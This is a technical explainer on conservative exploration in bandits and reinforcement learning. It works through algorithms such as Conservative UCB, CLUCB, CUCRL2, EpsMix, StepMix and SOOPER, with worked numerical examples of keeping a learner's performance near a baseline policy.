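$$0.5\,(t-1) + 0 \ \ge\ 0.9 \times 0.5\,t,$$

which first holds in round 10. With 1% slack it first holds in round 100. In general the first trial comes when $t \ge 1/\alpha$, whatever the default's click rate, because $\mu_0$ appears on both sides and cancels.

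After round 10 the estimated budget is back at zero. One trial says little about a page, so the lower bound stays at zero and the next trial has to wait until round 20. At first, then, Conservative UCB behaves like the A/B test and gives one visitor in ten to the alternatives. It departs from the test once a lower bound rises, and this can take a while. In the simpler of the two formulas that Wu and colleagues give, the interval extends

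$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(K s^3/\delta)}{s}}$$

on either side of the average after $s$ trials, where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that some interval is wrong. With four alternatives and $\delta$ at one in 10,000, a page that averages 0.6 needs 142 trials before its lower bound exceeds zero. At one trial every ten rounds, that takes at least 1,420 rounds, and longer in practice because the other pages use some of the trials. Clicks vary less than the noise this formula allows for, so a formula made for clicks would need fewer.

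With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the intervals hold, and the constraint is then satisfied in every round. Zonlex doesn't need to know the default's click rate exactly. The algorithm can estimate it along with the others and use its upper bound when calculating what the company must earn. This raises the regret bound only slightly.

### Saving first or saving as needed

Wu and colleagues compare their algorithm with a simpler one, BudgetFirst. It shows only the default page until it has saved enough to cover the largest regret that ordinary UCB is likely to incur over the whole planning period. Then it runs ordinary UCB without further checks. If that regret is $R_{\text{worst}}$, the saving phase lasts

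$$t_0 = \frac{R_{\text{worst}}}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

rounds. Suppose $R_{\text{worst}}$ is 200 clicks over 10,000 visitors. At 0.05 per visitor, BudgetFirst shows the default 4,000 times before it tries anything else. If the best page has a click rate of 0.6, those rounds cost 400 clicks in regret, twice the amount they insure against. With a best page at 0.9 they would cost eight times that amount. This is what it means for the cost of safety to be multiplicative: it scales with the regret of learning, and so with the square root of the number of rounds. The algorithm also has to know the planning period in advance.

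Conservative UCB pays an additive cost. Its regret is of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The first term is the usual regret of UCB and the second is the price of the constraint. When the number of visitors rises from 10,000 to a million, BudgetFirst's saving phase becomes ten times as long. With the interval formula above and $\delta$ fixed, $L$ rises by about 36%.

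The difference follows from the proof. Once the data show that an option is poor, its upper bound drops below that of the best option and the algorithm stops proposing it. Each option can therefore take only a limited amount from the estimated budget. Showing the default adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget each time, so dividing the total amount taken by $\alpha\mu_0$ gives a limit on how often the algorithm has to show it. Each time it does, it adds $\mu^* - \mu_0$ to the regret, which is little if the default is already close to the best option.

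Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Take any algorithm that keeps its expected total above $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 n$ whatever the alternatives are worth. For some set of alternatives, its expected regret is at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{Kn}}{7.2}\right\}$$

with the constants rounded, provided the default's reward is not too close to 0 or 1. Up to the logarithmic factor, this matches what Conservative UCB achieves in the worst case, so the additive cost is unavoidable. For ordinary amounts of slack, however, the bound says little about the price of safety. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and a default at 0.5, the first term is larger only when the slack is below about 0.6%. At 10% the floor comes entirely from the normal cost of learning.

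The lower bound requires the constraint to hold only in the last round, so dropping the guarantee for earlier rounds would not improve the order of the worst-case regret. The experiments show that dropping it can still help a great deal on a typical problem.

If an adversary chooses the alternatives' rewards each round, a similar strategy still meets the constraint, but the additive term in its bound grows with $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the problem is that much harder or their analysis is loose.

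### Experiments and excessive caution

Wu and colleagues simulated a default with an average reward of 0.5, one better option at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, averaging about 4,000 runs for each data point. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret of Conservative UCB rose as the slack approached zero. With the slack fixed at 10%, its average regret came close to that of ordinary UCB as the number of rounds grew. Not knowing the default's reward made a relatively small difference. Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm that is free to explore early, had very low regret but broke the constraint in the first rounds.

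Much of Conservative UCB's extra regret comes from its estimates of the budget. In this experiment, a trial of one of the worse options actually uses up 0.05 of the budget, which one showing of the default restores. As long as the option's lower bound is zero, the algorithm subtracts 0.45, nine times as much. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) tested a version that was given the true budget. Its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's, so the constraint itself added very little.

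A real learner has no access to the true budget, but Garcelon and colleagues made two changes that bring it closer to a learner that does. First, their algorithm adds up the rewards received and subtracts one margin for noise, whereas Conservative UCB adds up a separate lower bound for each past choice. Second, if the most promising option fails the test, the algorithm looks for the next most promising one that passes before choosing the default. They generated 70 random problems with ten options each and a slack of 5%. On the problem where their algorithm had the smallest advantage, it cut the regret by more than 51%. The first change alone achieved 43% and the second alone 12%.

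Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, apply the constraint to the rewards actually received. Their algorithm tries an alternative only if the total would stay high enough even with a reward of zero. In the Zonlex example, the first trial again comes in round 10. If that visitor clicks, the total is 5.5, which meets the requirement of 5.4 for round 12 without further clicks. The algorithm can therefore run two more trials immediately, while Conservative UCB would wait until round 20. In simulations with 24 to 144 options, this algorithm showed the default less often than Conservative UCB and had significantly lower regret. Its constraint also holds with certainty, but only if the default gives a known, constant reward or one within a known range. A bank deposit, one of their examples, fits this condition better than a web page does.

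Garcelon and colleagues also consider a manager who checks the total only every $T$ rounds. The learner may then fall short between checks, as long as showing the default until the next check would make up the difference. With a check every 100 rounds, Zonlex could try untested pages on its first ten visitors and show the default to the next 90. Even if nobody clicked on the new pages, the total would reach the required 45 by the check. The original constraint would spread those ten trials over rounds 10, 20 and so on up to 100, so the company would learn the same things much later. The early shortfall is acceptable only if the company's cash reserves can cover it.

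### Options that share features

Conservative UCB treats each option as unrelated to the others, so a company with thousands of possible pages must learn about each one separately. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each option by a list of $d$ features $\phi$, which may include facts about the current visitor. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, $\langle\theta^*, \phi\rangle$, with unknown weights $\theta^*$. Trying one page therefore also gives information about other pages with similar features. The baseline can be a policy that shows different pages to different visitors.

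Their algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set $\mathcal{C}_t$ of all weights that are plausible given the data. It proposes the option with the highest reward under any weights in the set, then calculates the total under the worst ones:

$$\sum_{i \in D} r_{b_i} + \min_{\theta \in \mathcal{C}_t} \Big\langle \theta,\ \phi_{\text{new}} + \sum_{i \in E} \phi_i \Big\rangle \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_{b_i}.$$

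Here $D$ is the set of past rounds in which the algorithm followed the baseline, $E$ is the set in which it explored, and $r_{b_i}$ is the baseline's expected reward in round $i$. If the inequality does not hold, the algorithm follows the baseline.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that this happens only a limited number of times, however long the algorithm runs, so the total performance lost to the constraint does not grow with the number of rounds. Du and colleagues point out that the limit depends on the accepted failure probability $\delta$, which researchers usually make smaller for longer runs. With the common choice $\delta = 1/T$ for $T$ rounds, this loss again grows logarithmically.

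In simulations with 100 options, four features and the tenth-best option as the baseline, CLUCB never broke the constraint. The ordinary linear algorithm broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when the slack was small. CLUCB only followed the baseline at first, and its regret per round then approached that of the ordinary algorithm.

Garcelon and colleagues ran a similar comparison with real joke ratings from 19,181 users. The learner had to work out a new user's preferences among 40 jokes, with the tenth-best joke as its baseline and a slack of only 1%. Their improved algorithm had less than half the regret of CLUCB.

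### Feedback from comparisons

Sometimes users say which of two options they prefer instead of rating one, as people do when companies collect feedback to train language models. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that CLUCB's test can fail with this kind of feedback. Comparisons reveal only the differences between options, so users would make the same choices if every option were better by the same amount. The learner may therefore never find out how high its total is, so its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

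Deb and colleagues instead score an option by its probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences between options. They also change the fallback, pairing the baseline with the option expected to be most informative. Pairing the baseline with itself would teach the learner nothing, because the user would be choosing at random. The new pairing always satisfies their safety constraint, which counts only the better option in each pair, but the user may see a very poor answer beside the acceptable one.

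In a simulation with 5% slack, an unconstrained algorithm fell to 84% of the baseline's cumulative score and stayed below the required 95% for roughly the first 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99%, but it had 1.39 times the unconstrained algorithm's regret. Always choosing the baseline had 3.5 times the conservative version's regret. Deb and colleagues tuned the algorithms beyond what their theory covers, so the evidence for safety in these runs is experimental.

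### Limits on each round and on the total loss

For Zonlex, saving in some rounds and spending in others is harmless, since a click lost on one visitor is worth as much as a click gained on another. In a clinical trial, a cumulative constraint would let nine patients on the standard treatment pay for a tenth who receives something useless. A *stage-wise* constraint rules this out by requiring

$$r_t \ge (1-\alpha)\,r_{b_t}$$

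in every round separately, where $r_t$ is the expected reward of the chosen action. Past gains then count for nothing. As Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, point out, a learner that meets this requirement in every round also meets the cumulative one, provided the failure probabilities of all the rounds add up to no more than $\delta$.

With unrelated options, a stage-wise learner could never start. An untested page has a lower bound of zero, the requirement is 0.45, and no amount of saving closes the gap. The learner needs actions that it can change by small amounts, such as doses or prices, and some knowledge of how reward depends on them. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, follow Khezeli and Bitar in mixing the baseline action with a small random variation:

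$$x_t = (1-\rho)\,x_{b_t} + \rho\,\zeta_t.$$

Suppose the baseline earns 0.5, the slack is 10% and the variation $\zeta_t$ on its own could earn as little as $-1$. Then $\rho$ can be at most 1/30, which gives a worst-case reward of $\frac{29}{30}\times 0.5 - \frac{1}{30} = 0.45$. The learner uses many such small variations to estimate how reward depends on the action, and the set of actions it can show to be safe gradually expands.

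Because the variations provide information in every direction, Moradipari and colleagues' algorithm needs these cautious actions only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds. The known limit for Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm was of order $\sqrt{T}$. However, the new limit can grow by up to a factor of 16 when the slack halves. In a simulation with 20% slack and a baseline that earned 0.5, the first actions earned about 0.475 in expectation, and none of the first 3,000 rounds fell below the required 0.4. This stage-wise constraint limits the expected result of each treatment, so an individual patient can still do badly by chance. Moradipari and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that such a constraint keeps experiments from harming any single patient. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same constraint.

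Both kinds of constraint allow the total loss to grow in proportion to the number of visitors. At 10% slack, Zonlex could lose 50,000 clicks over a million visitors without breaking either. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents an algorithm whose expected loss relative to the baseline grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The algorithm chooses combinations of components, such as the roads that make up a route. Its guarantee covers the expected loss at any given time, while Wu and colleagues' constraint holds with high probability throughout the run. The guarantee also requires a baseline that uses every component some of the time, so that following the baseline provides information about the alternatives. A routing policy that varies its routes may meet this requirement, but a default page that is the same for every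 visitor does not.

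## Tasks with changing states: staying level with the baseline over time

Every visitor who sees Zonlex's default page adds the same small amount to the budget, whatever the company showed earlier visitors. This is no longer true once actions change the state.

For example, a factory machine might earn 10 a day under its existing operating rules, which serve as the baseline. With 10% slack the learner has to average 9, so each day on the baseline adds 1 to the budget. The learner then proposes to run the machine faster for a day, which earns 12 and would pass a test of the immediate reward. But the fast day wears the machine down, and for the ten days until its next overhaul the baseline earns only 6 a day. Even though the learner returns to the baseline at once, it loses 3 from its budget on each of those days, 30 in total. The fast day itself added 3, so the net loss is 27, which takes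 27 ordinary days to recover.

Garcelon and colleagues were the first to analyze this problem, in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Much of the difficulty is in stating the condition, and they rejected three of the four versions they considered.

### Four versions of the condition

The closest translation from bandits replaces the reward of each action with the *gain* $g^{\pi}$ of the policy in use, which is its average reward per step in the long run:

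$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} g^{\pi_i} \ge (1-\alpha)\, t\, g^{\pi_b}.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the policy in use at step $i$ and $\pi_b$ is the baseline. But a policy can take a long time to reach its long-run average. For example, a policy might begin with a 50-day rebuild of the machine and earn 12 a day from then on. Its gain is 12, so it meets the condition on all 50 days, even though the factory earns nothing over that time and the baseline would have earned 500.

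Counting the rewards actually received avoids this:

$$G_t \ge (1-\alpha)\, G_t^b.$$

Here $G_t = r_1 + \dots + r_t$ is the total reward the learner has received after $t$ steps, and $G_t^b$ is the total the baseline would have received over the same steps. No algorithm can guarantee this condition, because even the optimal policy may receive low rewards by chance. An allowance for chance would have to grow with $\sqrt{t}$, so the condition would permit larger and larger shortfalls. The learner also never observes $G_t^b$. Du and colleagues could constrain realised rewards in a bandit because they assumed a default whose reward was known.

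Taking the expectation of both sides removes the luck:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathfrak{A}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i\right] \ge (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i\right].$$

The left side averages over every run that the learning algorithm $\mathfrak{A}$ might have had. This requirement is sensible and accounts for the worn machine, but the operator sees only one run and so cannot check it during learning. The learner could approximate the average by simulating itself many times in an estimated model of the system, but that would take a prohibitive amount of computation. The error would also keep growing, because if the model is off by $\epsilon_t$ per step, the estimated total is off by about $t\epsilon_t$.

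Garcelon and colleagues settled on a condition that takes the policies played so far, $\mu_t = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t)$, as given:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\Big|\, \mu_t\right] \ge (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\Big|\, \pi_b\right].$$

This condition penalizes the learner for choosing poor policies, but not for unlucky breakdowns. Chance still influences which policies the learner picks, so the condition has to hold with high probability. It is also stricter than the full expectation in one respect. If an algorithm plays terrible policies in one run out of five, the other four runs could make up for them on average, but that would not help an operator who got the bad run. Such an algorithm fails the conditional version.

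### Episodes that start afresh

The condition becomes much simpler if the task consists of episodes of fixed length $H$ and the system returns to a starting state $\bar s$ after each one. A worn machine then does harm only until the end of the episode, and the condition looks like the one for bandits, with a whole policy in place of an action:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V^{\pi_j}(\bar s) \ge (1-\alpha)\, k\, V^{\pi_b}(\bar s) \quad \text{for every episode } k.$$

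As in Conservative UCB, the learner counts each exploratory episode at a lower bound on its value and each baseline episode at the baseline's value. Suppose the baseline is worth 50 per episode and the slack is 10%, so the required total rises by 45 with each episode. Early data show that the learner's first proposal is worth at least 20. After the learner tries it once, the data support a lower bound of 30 for the next proposal.

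| Episode | Lower bound for the proposal | Total if the learner plays it | Required total | Policy played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 220 | 225 | baseline |
| 6 | 20 | 270 | 270 | proposal |
| 7 | 30 | 300 | 315 | baseline |
| 8 | 30 | 350 | 360 | baseline |
| 9 | 30 | 400 | 405 | baseline |
| 10 | 30 | 450 | 450 | proposal |

The lower bound stays at 30 from episode 7 to episode 10 because this version of the algorithm stores data only from exploratory episodes. If the learner also went back and raised its estimate for episode 6 from 20 to 30, it could explore again in episode 8. A proposal needs no savings once its lower bound reaches 45.

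### CUCRL2: a task without resets

Many systems never return to a starting state. For these, Garcelon and colleagues modified UCRL2, an existing algorithm that explores without regard to a baseline. Their version, CUCRL2, divides time into stretches that they also call episodes, though nothing resets between them. At the start of each one the algorithm

1. estimates the reward of every action in every state and the probabilities of the states that follow, with a confidence interval around each estimate,
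2. finds the policy with the highest gain in any model that fits inside those intervals,
3. evaluates the same policy in the least favourable model that fits, which gives a lower bound on its performance,
4. and plays that policy until the episode ends if the conservative condition still holds at the lower bound, or the baseline if it does not.

The evaluation has to allow for the state in which a policy takes over. The *bias* $h^{\pi}(s)$ is the difference that starting in $s$ makes to a policy's total earnings, compared with earning at its long-run rate, the gain $g^{\pi}$. The span $sp(h^{\pi})$ is the difference in bias between the best and the worst starting state. Over $t$ steps the expected total lies between $t g^{\pi} - sp(h^{\pi})$ and $t g^{\pi} + sp(h^{\pi})$. If a policy earns 40 less in total when it starts with a worn machine, the worst state, than when it starts in the best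 state, and its gain is 10 a day, then its expected total over 100 days is between 960 and 1,040.

CUCRL2 uses the lower figure for itself and the upper one for the baseline. Leaving out a small numerical error, its test is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left[ T_j\, g_j^- - sp(h_j^-) \right] \ge (1-\alpha)\left[\, t\, g^{\pi_b} + sp(h^{\pi_b}) \right],$$

where $T_j$ is the length of episode $j$, $t$ is the total number of steps, and the minus signs mark pessimistic estimates. The algorithm has to predict how long the next episode will last, since it can't know in advance. It therefore ends every episode at most one step later than the length of the previous one, and earlier if the learner has doubled its experience of some action in some state.

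This test subtracts one span from the budget for each change of policy, including a return to the baseline. In the inventory problem that Garcelon and colleagues simulated, the baseline had a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651. With 5% slack, each step on the baseline adds about 0.028 to the budget, so a baseline episode must last 24 steps before it produces a net increase. The subtraction is pessimistic because the learner will not usually return to the baseline in the worst possible state, but the algorithm subtracts the full span regardless of the state.

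All of this assumes the operator knows the baseline's gain and bias, which is reasonable for a controller with a long record. Without them, CUCRL2 would use an optimistic estimate of the baseline when setting the requirement and a pessimistic one when adding up its own results. Garcelon and colleagues call this approach very pessimistic and suspect that better ones exist.

### What the guarantee costs

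Over $T$ steps, CUCRL2 has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the same as UCRL2, and with high probability it satisfies the condition at every step. The learner may have to follow the baseline for a number of steps that grows with $\sqrt{T}$, whereas in a bandit that number hardly grows. This is partly because the span is counted once per episode, and the number of episodes also grows with the length of the run. When the slack $\alpha$ halves, one part of the upper bound on baseline steps doubles and another quadruples.

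Unlike the analysis of UCRL2, the proof also assumes that every policy, however bad, eventually reaches every state from every other. The bound depends on the *worst-case diameter*, the longest expected time that any policy takes to get from one state to another, while UCRL2's regret depends only on the time that the quickest policy takes. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a cautious learner can avoid this dependence. The reachability assumption is severe for safety because it rules out permanent damage. Under it, a machine may take very long to recover, but it always recovers, even if the learner keeps running it in the worst possible way.

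With episodes that start afresh, the assumption is unnecessary and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. The additive cost in the regret is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\alpha r_b\,(\Delta_b + \alpha r_b)},$$

where $r_b$ is the baseline's lowest value over starting states and $\Delta_b$ is the smallest gap between the optimal policy's value and the baseline's. A weak baseline with a large gap makes the constraint cheaper, since the learner soon finds something better and earns its budget back faster.

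These bounds describe how regret grows, and their constants are very large. For a grid of 12 cells with four moves, 10 steps per episode and 5% slack, the additive term in the bound exceeds 500 million. Garcelon and colleagues ran an experiment of this size for 3,000 episodes, where regret could not have exceeded 30,000 whatever the learner did.

### Inventory, a pit and a machine with several parts

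In practice the algorithms did far better than their bounds. In the inventory problem, a store has room for 6 items and faces random monthly demand. Each order costs 4 plus 2 per item, storage costs 1 per item, and a sale brings in 8. The baseline uses a simple threshold rule to restock to 4 items and earns 0.565 per step after scaling, against 0.603 for the optimal policy. Garcelon and colleagues averaged 100 runs of 70,000 steps. CUCRL2 began by following the baseline, then mixed in exploratory policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It reached this last stage sooner when it had more slack. In the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 never violated the condition at any slack they tried, while UCRL2 often violated it, especially when the slack was small.

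Each of those steps stands for a month, so a run covers more than 5,800 years. The experiment shows that the method works as designed, but no shop could use it at this pace. A controller that acts every second would take as many steps in less than a day.

In the grid experiment, a learner had to reach a goal without falling into a pit, and the baseline took a path around it. The unconstrained algorithm violated the condition in 83% of the first 300 episodes. A harder test was to maintain a system whose components share a load, so one failure strains the rest. The baseline earned 0.82 per step and the optimal policy 0.89, and the slack was only 0.1%. UCRL2 violated the condition 53% of the time during the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures. CUCRL2 never violated it but learned more slowly.

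In these experiments, CUCRL2 re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data, like the learner that raised its estimate for episode 6 in the example above. This speeds up exploration, but the regret proof does not cover it. The algorithms also need a model of the system with a manageable number of states. Garcelon and colleagues asked whether an algorithm without such a model could be conservative too. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) presented the first such algorithm with a proof, for continuous tasks with fixed-length episodes. Its learner estimates how a new policy would perform by reweighting data it has already collected, a technique called importance sampling. The paper also extended the approach to neural networks.

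### A minimum for every episode

A task with episodes can also have a stage-wise constraint, which sets a minimum for each episode separately. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, give the example of a robot learning to walk, where a good record does not make up for an episode that damages the robot. They require

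$$\mathbb{P}\left[V^{\pi_k}(\bar s) \ge v_{\min} \text{ for every episode } k\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

In each episode, the learner's policy can fall below the baseline's value by at most the margin $\kappa = V^{\pi_b}(\bar s) - v_{\min}$. Performance above the minimum in earlier episodes cannot offset a later shortfall, so Li and colleagues mix the exploratory policy with the baseline, giving the baseline enough weight for the mixture to meet the minimum.

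Their simpler algorithm, EpsMix, picks one of the two policies at random at the start of each episode. Take the earlier numbers, with a baseline worth 50, a minimum of 45 and a proposal worth at least 20. EpsMix plays the proposal with probability $q$, where

$$20q + 50(1-q) = 45,$$

so $q$ is one sixth. In the long run it explores about as often as a learner that saves up. The constraint holds only before the draw, however: when the draw favours the proposal, the expected result of that episode may be as low as 20. For the walking robot, this is hardly different from the cumulative condition.

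StepMix keeps the exploration within an episode smaller. It builds a series of policies that follow the baseline for a certain number of steps and the learner's policy after that, and calculates a lower bound for each. Suppose an episode has three steps and the bounds are as follows:

| Steps on the baseline | Steps on the learner's policy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 47 |
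| 1 | 2 | 38 |
| 0 | 3 | 20 |

Following the baseline for two steps gives a lower bound of 47, which meets the minimum of 45, but following it for only one step gives 38. StepMix mixes these two policies, giving the one-step policy a weight of $(47-45)/(47-38)$, or 22%. The learner therefore follows the baseline in the first step, takes its own action in the second with a probability of 22%, and acts freely in the third. The draw can still turn out badly, but the lower bound is then 38 instead of 20.

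Li and colleagues prove that the constraint adds only a fixed amount to the regret and leaves its main term unchanged. They compare their result with a lower bound from *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which holds for any algorithm that meets the weaker cumulative condition. In their formulas, the two additive terms differ by more than a constant factor, although they describe them as equal up to a constant. If $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the baseline and the optimal policy and $\kappa$ is the margin, the main part of their term grows with $\Delta_0/\kappa^2$ and the lower bound with $\Delta_0/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0))$, so the ratio is $1 + \Delta_0/\kappa$. For a baseline 20 below the optimum, the ratio is 5 with a margin of 5 and 21 with a margin of 1. The stricter constraint may account for some of this difference. Under the cumulative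 condition, a learner that has found a better policy adds the improvement to its budget, whereas under the stricter one each episode has only its own margin.

Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on small random problems with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. Neither violated the constraint in ten runs, and both reached the optimal policy, with EpsMix reaching it slightly sooner. An unconstrained algorithm fell below the minimum in the early episodes. They also compared their algorithms with two earlier ones for general safety constraints, DOPE and OptPess-LP. DOPE was the first to stop following the baseline but had much higher regret. OptPess-LP followed the baseline for the entire run, so it met the constraint but did not improve.

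### Exploring from a set of safe policies

Methods that constrain a separate cost signal cap the expected total cost at a limit $d$ and similarly start with one or more policies that stay within it. The baseline test is a special case of this constraint. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues set the cost of each step to $1-r$ and the limit to $H - v_{\min}$. A policy then stays within the limit exactly when its value is at least $v_{\min}$.

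*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) explains why it is not enough to search the initial set of safe policies for the one with the highest reward. The best policy may lie outside that set, and the learner can add it only after collecting data that show it to be safe. A learner that looks only for reward may never collect those data. ActSafe therefore spends its first episodes on the safe policies that visit the states it has learned least about. As its model improves, it adds policies close to those already in the set, and only later does it pursue reward. This approach is safe with respect to cost, but because the first stage ignores reward, a learner could stay within the cost limit throughout and still perform far below an existing controller.

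Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine the two stages in an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts from a single cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on old data, and checks before each action whether that policy could still finish the episode within the limit:

$$C_t + \gamma^t\, \bar Q(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

Here $C_t$ is the discounted cost so far, and $\bar Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action $a_t$ and then following the cautious policy. For example, ignoring discounting, say the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 12. If the estimate is 10, the total is 22 and the action goes ahead. If the estimate is 15, the total is 27 and the cautious policy takes over. The check would catch the fast day at the factory, because the estimate includes the cost of following the baseline on a worn machine.

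SOOPER trains in its own model of the system to learn when the fallback is worth avoiding. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would get from there. Wendl and colleagues prove that the limit holds in every episode with high probability and that the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting from a policy learned in a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within the limit throughout training and ended with roughly twice the reward of the initial policy.

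The initial policies also determine which policies the learner can reach. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite number of possible models of the system and accept a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened limit in all of them. Enforcing the limit only in the average model led to violations on both of their simulated tasks, in which a controller swings up a pendulum. They prove that the final policy is nearly optimal, but only among policies that the learner can reach from the initial set through a continuous series of safe ones. Suppose a car's initial policy passes safely to the left of an obstacle, but the faster route is to the right. Every policy halfway between the two drives into the obstacle, so the guarantee does not include the faster route. Adding a second initial policy that passes on the right, even a slow one,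 would solve the problem.

The margin of the initial policy determines how quickly exploration can proceed. In Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, the learner mixes policies at random in much the same way as EpsMix. If the cost limit is 10, the baseline costs 9 and a proposal might cost as much as 14, the learner has to play the baseline in 80% of episodes. With a baseline that costs 5, it needs only 44%. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore begins by searching for a safer baseline, under the protection of the original one, and explores from that. If $\kappa$ is the original margin and $\rho$ the largest that any policy achieves, the regret over $T$ episodes falls from order $\sqrt{T}/\kappa$ to

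$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{\kappa\rho}.$$

Ignoring the other factors in the bounds, this is a drop from 100,000 to 11,000 when $\kappa = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.1$ and there are a million episodes. A designer with several baselines could apply the same idea by using a weak baseline to set the minimum and a strong one as the fallback.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. The margin therefore multiplies the main term of their regret, while for Li and colleagues it affects only a fixed amount. Zuo and Stradi let an adversary change the objective in every episode, but much of the difference in regret probably comes from the constraint. When the constraint is a minimum return, a better policy is also a safer one, and the learner eventually stops needing the baseline. With a separate cost, the best policy may lie exactly at the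 limit, where the learner can hardly distinguish it from one slightly over.

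## Heuristic controllers as a limit at every step

Wendl and colleagues limit expected cost, so a single unlucky episode can still exceed the limit. Some systems need a limit for each run. In a data centre, for example, a day when jobs pile up harms waiting customers, even if most days go well. In *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) limit the cost in every round of every run relative to the cost of a baseline, which they call a policy prior.

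### The anytime-competitive constraint

In their main example, a data centre decides every hour how much energy to spend on jobs that can wait, such as training a model. Waiting for solar or wind power reduces emissions but lengthens the backlog. The baseline schedules as much computing as possible, which keeps the backlog short but ignores emissions and revenue. The learner's reward covers emissions and revenue, and a separate cost measures the backlog. This cost must satisfy

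$$J_h^{\pi} \le (1+\lambda)\,J_h^{\pi_b} + h\beta \quad \text{for every round } h \text{ of every run.}$$

Here $J_h^{\pi}$ is the learner's total cost in the first $h$ rounds, and $J_h^{\pi_b}$ is the total cost the baseline would have incurred in the same rounds. The proportional allowance is $\lambda$, and the fixed allowance per round is $\beta$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$, if the baseline would have incurred a total cost of 50 after five rounds, the learner's total cost may be at most 65.

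Garcelon and colleagues rejected a similar condition on the rewards actually received, because even an optimal policy can have bad luck. Yang and colleagues compare both policies under the same random events, so a sudden rush of jobs raises both sides of the inequality. A learner that copied the baseline in every round would have exactly the baseline's cost. It remains to limit the harm that each departure from the baseline can do, and for this the designer has to know several numbers:

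- the minimum cost of a round, $\epsilon$, which may be zero
- the most that a round's cost can change when the state or action changes by one unit, $L_c$
- the most that the next state can change when the state or action changes by one unit, $L_f$
- the most that the baseline's action can change when the state changes by one unit, $L_b$
- a function $p(k)$ that limits how far a disturbance can spread under the baseline. If two copies of the system start a distance $x$ apart, they are at most $p(k)\,x$ apart after $k$ rounds.

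### Using up the allowance

Suppose the learner's action in round $j$ differs from the baseline's by $d$. This can raise the cost of that round by $L_c d$. It also changes the next state, and with it the costs of later rounds, even if the learner follows the baseline from then on. In a run of $H$ rounds, one unit of deviation can therefore add at most

$$\Gamma_j = L_c + L_c(1+L_b)L_f \sum_{k=0}^{H-j-1} p(k)$$

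to the total cost. In each round the algorithm has an allowance $D_h$ and permits only actions $a$ for which

$$\Gamma_h\,\lVert a - \pi_b(s_h)\rVert \le D_h.$$

If the learner proposes an action outside this set, the algorithm takes the closest action inside it. The allowance starts at $\lambda\epsilon + \beta$ and grows by that amount each round, and any unused part carries over.

For example, suppose one unit of deviation can add 1 to the cost of the current round and 1 to the next, after which the baseline has removed its effect. Then $\Gamma$ is 2, except in the last round. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\beta = 2$, the first five rounds of a long run might go as follows:

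| Round | Allowance | Proposed deviation | Actual deviation | Used | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the baseline would use 30 kilowatt-hours in round 3 and the learner proposes 25, the data centre uses 28. With the same proposal in round 4, the data centre would use 29, because the learner has used up its savings.

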